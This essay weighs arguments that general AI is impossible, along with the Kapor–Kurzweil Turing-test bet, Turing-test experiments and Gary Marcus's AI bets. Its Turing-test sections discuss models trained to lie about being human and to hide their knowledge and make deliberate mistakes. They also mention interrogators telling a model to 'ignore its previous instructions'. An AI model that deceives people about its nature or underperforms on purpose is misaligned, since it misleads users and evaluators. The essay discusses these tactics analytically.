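
### What Dreyfus kept

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the last edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) narrowed his target to the attempt to produce general intelligence from symbols, facts and rules, which he declared had reached a dead end. He acknowledged that nobody had proved this kind of AI impossible. He argued that common sense is largely skill in dealing with things and people, which programmers cannot write down as a list of facts. We may follow a rule when we first learn to tie our shoelaces, but that doesn't mean we still follow it unconsciously every time we tie them.

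Dreyfus welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections, even though researchers run them on digital computers. The obstacle he identified had changed from the digital computer in 1965 to the symbolic program in 1992. This was a substantial change in what he ruled out, although he described his views over the years as forming one coherent position.

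Today's language models are neural networks running on digital computers, and they translate in context and solve riddles, which counts against the 1965 claim. They fit the 1992 claim well, because they learned from examples and nobody wrote their knowledge out as rules. A fair record would score the first claim as a loss for Dreyfus and the second as a provisional win. The win doesn't support the prediction that general AI will never arrive, which was not his view anyway. In his book's original introduction, reprinted in the 1992 edition, he wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with sense organs and a body, would no doubt be intelligent.

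### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, go further than Dreyfus did. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". They rely on two premises:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system (roughly, one whose many parts keep changing one another's behaviour).
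2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that allows it to operate inside a computer.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer can simulate even a continuous process if a precise mathematical function relates its inputs to its outputs. Landgrebe and Smith in effect deny that the brain meets this condition.

Even if they are right, their conclusion also requires that a machine can match human intelligence only by running a model of the brain. This premise is the weakest part of the argument. In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues saw no reason to require a human-like architecture. People with different brains can also be equally intelligent, so an approximate model of the brain, or a quite different system, might be enough.

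Conversation is a good test of the missing premise because it is open-ended and every remark changes what can sensibly come next. If holding a conversation required a working model of the brain, computers should fail at it. Nobody built a model of the brain into today's language models, yet they hold long, fluent conversations on most subjects. A defender who replies that this is not conversation as people practise it should say what a judge would observe, as Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil did when they bet on the Turing test.

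*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its authors had more than two years to consider such systems before the second edition (2025), and the publisher describes the core argument as unchanged. The abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, gives the same two premises. Keeping them was consistent, because a system can converse fluently without equalling human intelligence overall.

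Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The university's announcement, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), included the reply "not by 2025, not ever!" The year 2025 ended without agreement that any system had surpassed human intelligence, which counts against Musk's forecast but is very weak evidence for "not ever", since many people who expect general AI expected it after 2025.

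In the same announcement, Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more important than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." His claim therefore sounds more like impossibility with current mathematics than impossibility in principle, so a mathematician could weaken the argument by finding a usable way to model complex systems, without building any AI.

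Readers have also used the book to answer questions it doesn't address. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose it after looking for the best book-length technical case against imminent, world-ending AI. But someone worried about the next ten years needs a forecast only for those years, and an AI system might be dangerous without matching people at everything. The NCOR Wiki, a University at Buffalo site, lists one interview with the claim that general AI is impossible in its title and another called "Why AI Will Never Become Conscious". The hosts may have chosen those titles, but the two claims are separate, and no benchmark result could settle the one about consciousness.

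### A proof that learning is intractable

The most precise impossibility argument is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a peer-reviewed 2024 paper by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues. They claim to prove that creating AI with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish the larger cases. For example, checking every possible 300-bit program would require about 10⁹⁰ checks, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

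They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw examples of situations paired with the ways people behave in them. From these she must find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of those acceptable in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as the length *n* of the situation's description grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

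This is a very low standard. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are acceptable, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program has to succeed 1.01% of the time. The method for finding such a program may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. If meeting this standard is intractable, so is producing any good imitation of people.

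The proof links Dr Ingenia's task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which complexity theorists already regard as intractable. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. The argument then runs as follows:

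1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that succeeds at her task.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. If a perfect short program exists, her method can find one that beats chance, and fresh examples will confirm this.
4. If no short program beats chance, whatever her method returns will fail on fresh examples.
5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution should exist, she cannot have such a method.

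Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems people build in the near future are at best "decoys", which look like human cognition without having it. Although they write of "creating" such systems, their theorem covers only learning from data, not designing a system from a correct theory of the mind. According to a report of a talk on the work, published in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network's design.

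### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that step 2 is flawed. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from any source, provided a computer can generate them efficiently. A method could fail on these examples and still succeed on human behaviour, so its failure on them doesn't show that it would fail on human behaviour.

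Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A record of human chess moves reflects the rules of chess, for instance, and photographs have regularities that random patterns of dots lack. If the proof ignores all such structure, it should apply equally to any other learning task. The mathematics stays the same if "human-like AI" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. Guerzhoy also gives the simpler example of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below a fixed level, which is clearly tractable.

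Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can succeed if the theorem concerns arbitrary sources. In that case, the theorem shows that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

He reads the paper, and a post by van Rooij, as arguing in defence that the paper's sources are not wholly arbitrary, because a computer must be able to generate the examples efficiently. He replies that this condition still admits sources that nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour, such as a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way designed to be impractical to reverse.

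A better defence might be that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads. Writing down the intermediate steps may make the behaviour easier to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning may well be impossible, but for an uninteresting reason.

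This objection seems decisive against the claim about human-like AI, though it leaves the theorem intact. Human behaviour is far broader than a set of photographs, but the proof makes no use of that breadth, so the difference does not answer the objection. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown the opposite. The structure of human behaviour might still be too hard to learn, and nobody may ever find a network design that suits it.

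The release of a more capable AI system cannot refute the theorem, which concerns the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, but it can count against the assumption that human behaviour is one of those cases. Language models already predict what people write far better than chance. A defender can reply that written text is only a small part of human behaviour, but should name in advance a part that learning systems will not predict.

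### If people could build it but never do

A sceptic could give up all these arguments and still say "never" because they expect people to run out of money, ban general AI or destroy themselves first. An impressive release may make this forecast less likely to hold by attracting investors, and more likely to hold by frightening governments into a ban. Forecasts about spending and legislation would test the claim more directly than a benchmark score would.

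The reasons behind a probability of "never" therefore determine how far a release should lower it. Suppose two sceptics both give "never" 80% and general AI 20%. The first divides the 80% into 70% for "impossible in principle" and 10% for "possible, but nobody will build it", while the second reverses those figures. If some result short of general AI convinces both that it is possible, and gives them no other information, the first sceptic's "never" falls to 10/30, or 33%, while the second's falls only to 70/90, or 78%.

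## The Kapor-Kurzweil bet on the Turing test by 2029

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The test requires a machine to pass as human in conversation by text. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil took the other side. It was the first wager on Long Bets, where the Long Now Foundation administers public bets about the distant future. According to Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

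Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, granted that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam, because such tests reward recall. He thought impersonating a person was much harder, because a conversation can turn to anything in human experience, and computers have no body, senses or feelings. He argued that most of what people know about such experience is tacit and unwritten, so a computer could scan a whole library without learning it, and a smart judge would notice what it lacked.

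Kurzweil argued that computing power would keep growing exponentially and would match the brain's before 2020. He expected scientists to scan the brain and work out its methods region by region, well within thirty years. A machine built on those methods would educate itself by reading all human literature and millions of websites. He also claimed that a machine without human-level intelligence could not pass a properly designed test by using any set of simpler tricks.

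Each argument has held up only in part. Language models converse fluently without a model of the brain, so fluent conversation did not require Kurzweil's second step. They learned from enormous amounts of text, which is close to his third step and the approach Kapor expected to fail. Kapor may still be right that a patient judge would find something missing, and the rules of the bet give judges plenty of time to look.

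### What counts as a pass

Kurzweil wrote the rules in consultation with Kapor and explains them in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). A committee of three runs the test. Kapor and Kurzweil each serve on it or name someone to serve in their place, and these two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.

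Each of the three judges interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session needs at least three trials. The computer will have to invent a life story, and the human candidates are allowed to do the same. Judges and human foils must not be enhanced by machine intelligence, including an external computer, which seems to bar judges from consulting a chatbot.

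The computer has to meet two thresholds:

- **Verdict:** each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must call the computer human.
- **Ranking:** each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

The following result would just pass. Assume that each judge calls the candidate in last place a machine and the other three human.

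| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The computer fools judges 1 and 2 and ties with foils A and B on median rank. If judge 2 instead finds foil A slightly more human than the computer and swaps their ranks, the computer still meets the verdict threshold, because judge 2 still thinks it is human. But foil A's median rank rises to 3, so the computer matches only foil B and fails.

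Under the ranking threshold, a computer that perfectly imitated an ordinary person would still fail a trial almost half the time, because the judges could only guess at how to rank the candidates. Three judges can rank four candidates in 13,824 ways, and the computer passes in 7,776 of them, or 56%. To pass reliably, the computer has to seem more human than most of the foils.

The rules also include no method for combining the three trials. If the trials are independent, the perfect imitator passes all three 18% of the time, at least two 59% of the time and at least one 92% of the time. The committee would have to choose one of these standards, and its choice could easily decide the bet.

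Kurzweil can make several attempts. He or a committee member may call an early session by raising the money for it, although the foundation does not have to hold more than two before the final session in 2029. Whoever calls a session also chooses the computer. Kurzweil wins if any computer passes before the end of 2029.

### Experiments since 2014

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. To pass, the chatbot had to fool more than 30% of judges in five-minute conversations, as Knibbs reported in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in accepting the result, but he found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

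The evidence from recent years is much better. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe experiments whose first results they released in 2025. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

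Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 205 online workers and games fixed at 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
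| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A rate of 50% means that interrogators could do no better than guess. GPT-4.5 with a persona did significantly better than the people it competed against. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not picking at random.

Longer conversations may have lowered LLaMA's score, even though it was 56% in both the five-minute and 15-minute tests. The 15-minute test used only online workers, and that group had picked LLaMA as the human 65% of the time in the five-minute test, so the fair comparison is between 65% and 56%. With about 150 games on each side, the drop could be chance, but the results give little reason to think that two hours would make no difference.

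In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report the longest games so far, from a test they ran in Finnish in May 2026. They preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail because its training data contain less Finnish than English. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but in the 23 exchanges where they cited it, they were right twice and wrong 15 times.

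The median judge in those games asked only five questions. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, compared with the bet's two hours, and each participant used that time to answer someone else's questions as well as ask their own. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, so that a difference in length wouldn't reveal which was the model.

People still identify machines more often in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. This result helps Kapor very little because the bet allows only text.

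Tests of Kapor's argument about experience have had mixed results. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies in Jones and Bergen's games. They suggest that models' training data includes a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which would weaken the claim that such knowledge is never written down. But Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not discuss fear or training discipline convincingly. Specialists seem able to find gaps that people outside their field miss.

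None of these results settles the bet. A two-hour interview is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longer games, and the judge talks to one candidate at a time, so there is time to return to an invented life story and check whether it is still consistent. The committee can also choose judges who know how language models fail. Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, and a prepared judge would probably try both in the first few minutes. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, expert interrogators and paid incentives to future work.

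The experiments should still somewhat raise a forecaster's estimate of Kurzweil's chances. Models that failed a five-minute test would almost certainly fail a two-hour one, and models have now passed five-minute tests.

### Two crowds and one bet

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on Metaculus about the bet. On 30 October 2025, the 525 people who had answered gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On Manifold, where users bet play money on the answers to questions, a market with 985 traders stood at 54% on 10 June 2026. The difference in dates explains almost none of this gap, because Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed the same market at 52% on 4 November 2025, five days after the Metaculus figure.

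Differences in wording don't explain much either. A separate Manifold market with the same title as Barnett's question stood at 55% that day. It also doesn't seem to matter whether the Long Now Foundation has to name the winner. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves only on the foundation's announcement, and it still stood at 60% in July 2025.

People have different reasons to update on the two sites. A Metaculus forecast costs nothing to make and can stay on the site after its author has stopped thinking about the question. Barnett's question gained only one forecaster between 19 September and 30 October 2025. A Manifold trader who believes the 85% figure could buy at 54% and expect a 57% gain, but would have to leave the money there for three and a half years. Traders who can profit sooner elsewhere may leave a price uncorrected even if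 they think it is wrong.

People may also agree about the technology but disagree about the procedure. Suppose both crowds think there is a 90% chance that a capable enough system will exist in time. Metaculus's 85% then implies a 94% chance that somebody enters the system in an official session and the committee passes it, while Manifold's 54% implies only a 60% chance. The two crowds could plausibly differ that much because the committee still has so much to decide.

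Metaculus's 85% looks high beside another forecast on the site. In October 2025, the median forecast on its question about a long, informed, adversarial Turing test (Metaculus, 2022) was 10 May 2029, which implies only slightly more than an even chance before 2030. That test may be harder than the bet's, but the two are similar. Manifold's figure seems easier to defend, unless the committee accepts a single successful trial or the judges find the computer more human than the foils, as Jones and Bergen's interrogators did with GPT-4.5.

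A forecast that gives Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning will have a Brier score of 0.02 if he wins and 0.72 if Kapor wins. For a 54% forecast, the scores will be 0.21 and 0.29.

### Could Kapor win by the letter?

In 2002 the question was whether a machine could ever be good enough to pass. Developers now train their models to tell users that they are AI, and a model that tells the judges this fails, however intelligent it is. Jones and Bergen note that a language model without any prompt would fail in this way. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms.

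This seems too strong. GPT-5 passed as human for 15 minutes with only a written persona, and Jones and Bergen point out that developers could train the same behaviour into a model directly. Kurzweil may choose the computer, so he needs only one developer willing to build an impostor for the test. It is less certain that anyone will pay to build one that can fool a hostile judge for two hours, since a company selling an honest assistant has little use for it.

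A computer can also fail the test by being too capable. Some of the most accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's games were based on a witness not knowing something that any AI should know. To pass, a model has to hide most of what it knows and make ordinary mistakes at an ordinary speed. That takes some skill, but it has little to do with curing diseases or proving theorems, and a system that could do both might still lose the bet for Kurzweil.

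Kurzweil's only way to object would be to seek a change to the rules, which is allowed if they turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent of "determining human-level intelligence in a machine". He could argue that failing a machine for knowing too much is contrary to that intent. But any change would need Kapor's agreement, and the committee can act in place of either man only if he is unavailable.

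Kapor would have a good reason to refuse. His essay opens by presenting impersonation as the essence of the test, and he conceded from the start that machines might do well on exams. If no computer can impersonate a person for two hours by the end of 2029, he will have won the bet he made. But he expected computers to fail because they lack human experience, and that argument would remain untested if they failed because they admitted to being computers or answered too well.

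Conversely, a machine could win the bet for Kurzweil without having the human-level intelligence he thought a pass required, because its developers might have trained it to play one convincing character. Jones and Bergen regard the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems and would count it as only one kind of evidence about intelligence. Even a clear win for Kurzweil would therefore leave the arrival of general AI open to dispute.

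Either man could concede before the deadline, and traders on Manifold have speculated about both possibilities. Kapor might decide that current systems are capable enough, even if they are trained to admit they are machines. Kurzweil might decide that nobody will build a system meant to pass as human. Neither appears to have conceded by June 2026, when the Manifold market was still open. Kurzweil has less reason to concede early, because he wins if a machine passes at any session, whereas Kapor can't win until the end of 2029 unless Kurzweil concedes.

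## Gary Marcus's bets and the ten tasks

Kapor bet on a single kind of test, a long conversation. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who disputed the claim in *Nature* that general AI has arrived, prefers to bet on lists of practical tasks, such as following a film or writing a legal brief. He thinks general AI is possible. At an event in December 2025, he called large language models a "dress rehearsal" for it, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He argued that these models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, but that general AI could. He therefore forecasts that general AI won't arrive soon or through large language models, and his wagers put dates on the first part of that forecast.

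### Offers to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that he was wrong. His main argument was that learning systems get huge amounts of data about common situations and very little about unusual ones, so they can look nearly finished while still failing whenever something unexpected happens. He didn't think the problem was unsolvable, but he thought seven years might be too short to invent the missing tools and get them working outside the laboratory.

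With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking to a non-expert
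- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

Musk would win the bet if AI managed three of the tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. This change didn't disadvantage Musk, because he had never accepted the bet.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and others raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, reported that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, had offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. Shane Legg, who had helped popularize the term AGI, told Marcus he was happy with Marcus's definition.

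In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million, and Damion Hankejh, a supporter, raised the offer to $10 million. This bet was much safer for Marcus than his first, in 2022, which he would win only if AI failed at least three of five named tasks. Now, as Marcus explained in *superhuman agi is not nigh*, he needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. He admitted that he wouldn't have taken the other side either. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's guess as missed, so Marcus would probably have won. But Musk's claim was so strong that winning would have been little evidence of Marcus's own judgement.

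Musk has since made further forecasts. Marcus (2026) quotes the one from August 2026 in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and says he again offered $1 million and again heard nothing. The Russian site ixbt.com reported the September forecast in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026), and El Cronista reported the November statement in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

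| When Musk spoke | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI surpasses human intelligence | 2025 |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | around the end of 2025 |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | end of 2027 |
| September 2026 | AI surpasses people in all fields | end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | already here |

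Marcus accuses Musk of quietly moving the date from 2025 to 2027. This fairly describes Musk's forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026, although the later one leaves out physical work. But Musk also brought his date forward by four years in 2024, and his forecast for 2029 is still open. The predicted wait has changed less than the dates, from about 20 months in April 2024 to 16 months in August 2026.

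In November Musk did not name a model or give specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. Without agreed criteria, neither could show that the other was wrong.

### The terms of the Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years. Brundage expected rapid progress and agreed to a bet on ten tasks. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it manages seven or fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agreed that eight passes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

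The table gives the tasks in shortened form. The last two columns separate what a judge could measure from what would depend on taste or interpretation.

| | Task | What a judge can measure | What a judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters and plot twist | Invented events, wrong answers | Whether the jokes landed |
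| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Share of questions answered correctly | Which readings are correct |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Facts, checked against sources | "Engaging" |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Time taken, puzzles solved | How many games are "almost any" |
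| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whether the cases exist | "Cogent" and "persuasive" |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or with a non-expert | Failures in testing | How much testing is enough |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | Amount of human help | Literary quality |
| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Amount of human help | Dramatic quality |
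| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Amount of human help, whether the result holds up | Importance |
| 10 | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Whether the software accepts them | Whether the formal version states the same theorem |

Tasks 7 to 9 must involve little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the ten tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The film, novel, code and proof tasks come from the 2022 offer, and the other six come from Marcus's 2024 list. Marcus and Brundage dropped the kitchen task and all other physical work, partly because advances in hardware are hard to predict and partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

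Ten completely separate systems would not count as general, but developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, much as a person has to see films before writing a good screenplay. The computing and effort required must be modest, with suggested figures of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. The judges may consult anyone, take months to decide and rule on how general the successful systems are.

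One condition makes the bet considerably easier for Brundage. The judges decide whether success is technically feasible at modest cost by the deadline, so a task can count even if no existing system has attempted it. If no company builds a system to write novels because novels earn too little, the judges can still consider whether a company could have built one. This avoids the problem in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, where a lack of commercial interest might decide the outcome. But the panel would then have to imagine a book that nobody has produced and decide whether it would be good enough for a Pulitzer.

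Marcus and Brundage also clarified two tasks after agreeing on them. The biographies and obituaries must match *New York Times* obituaries in length and quality. This settles the length but requires another judgement, about quality.

The amendment on proofs is more precise. After Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, he and Davis, who had originally framed it, limited the test to proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that a system can connect to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. The page limit is still marked "to be announced". A system passes if it converts all 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics, but the judges have the final say.

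A perfect score on 20 papers is a demanding standard. A system that succeeds on each paper 95% of the time, independently, will pass the whole test only 36% of the time. It needs a success rate of nearly 97% per paper for an even chance of passing.

### What the odds reveal

Brundage stakes $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20/22, or about 91%. Marcus's is 2/22, or about 9%. If he had believed that Brundage was 80% likely to win, he would still have expected his charity to come out ahead:

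0.2 × $20,000 − 0.8 × $2,000 = $2,400.

Marcus could therefore have accepted the bet whether he was 10% or 99% sure that AI would fall short, which is why the terms warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and don't indicate any lack of confidence on Marcus's part.

Both men also pledged to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so charities receive $22,000 either way and the winner chooses which ones. The break-even probability stays at 91%, because Brundage risks control over $20,000 to gain control over $2,000. But losing may matter much less to him. If he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own, a loss costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and a win gains him $400. The pledge fits the bet's stated purpose of contributing to public discussion, but it makes the bet weaker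 evidence that Brundage believed 91%.

Even if AI passes the other seven tasks, Brundage needs it to pass at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9 to reach the threshold of eight. These three require prize-level books, screenplays and science. If he had been certain of the other seven and treated these three as independent and equally likely, he would have had to give each about a 55% chance within three years to reach an overall probability of 91%. A commenter on the bet thought these tasks went beyond general AI towards superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

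A group of 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At Brundage's 17% chance, a fair bet would have had him stake about $410 against Marcus's $2,000.

The same page listed a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030. If that question matched his offer to Musk, the crowd thought Marcus would very probably have lost the 2022 bet, even though it expected him to beat Brundage. The two forecasts are compatible because the 2022 offer allowed two more years and required only three of five tasks, none of which called for a prize-winning book or film.

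### Evidence on the tasks to late 2026

The most dramatic new evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that checks each step of a proof. A day later, the organizations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, said they had "full confidence" that it was correct, according to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale*.

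This bears most directly on **task 10**, the conversion of proofs. Shortly before OpenAI publicly released GPT-6 Astra in September, Marcus quoted Davis in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* as saying that the problem did not seem close to being solved. Davis gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had spent two years leading a project to formalize. Davis reasoned that Buzzard would be using AI if it could reduce that work to weeks.

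A Lean proof roughly eight times as long as Mathlib makes this assessment look dated. Task 10, unlike tasks 7 to 9, doesn't restrict human help. But Alpöge and Claude formalized an argument they had developed themselves, whereas the test requires 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Lean can also accept a faulty conversion, because a valid proof may not prove the statement its author says it proves, as *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* notes about earlier results from Astra. AI now seems likely to complete task 10 before the deadline, but a panel would still want to see the 20 papers.

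The Riemann proof is weaker evidence for **task 9**, Nobel-caliber discovery. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the AI for months. Alpöge gave Claude more credit. In a letter quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he said he had steered the work to the right starting point and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Choosing the starting point was still a substantial human contribution, and months of a mathematician's time might exceed the ten person-weeks suggested in the terms.

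Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. This is harder to reconcile with Alpöge's letter, in which he calls one of his starting ideas "new and shocking" and credits Claude with a surprising step later in the argument. It will take longer to judge whether the result changes how mathematicians work than whether it is correct. The panel would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, since there is no Nobel Prize for it.

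Before its release, Astra had solved ten open mathematical problems, reportedly for $2,000 in computing, far below the bet's suggested limit. Davis asked how many problems OpenAI had tried. Solving ten out of ten randomly chosen problems would mean much more than solving ten out of 50 chosen because they looked promising, or ten out of thousands. The number of attempts matters for any task that includes the word "reliably", but it matters less for task 9, because a single great discovery would be important however many failures came before it.

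The best evidence for **task 4**, new video games, is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Commercial games are longer and more varied, and many demand quick reactions. Still, the core of the task is working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, so a judge would have good reason to consider task 4 feasible. It should also be one of the easier tasks to settle, because the panel could choose several newly released games and watch a system play them.

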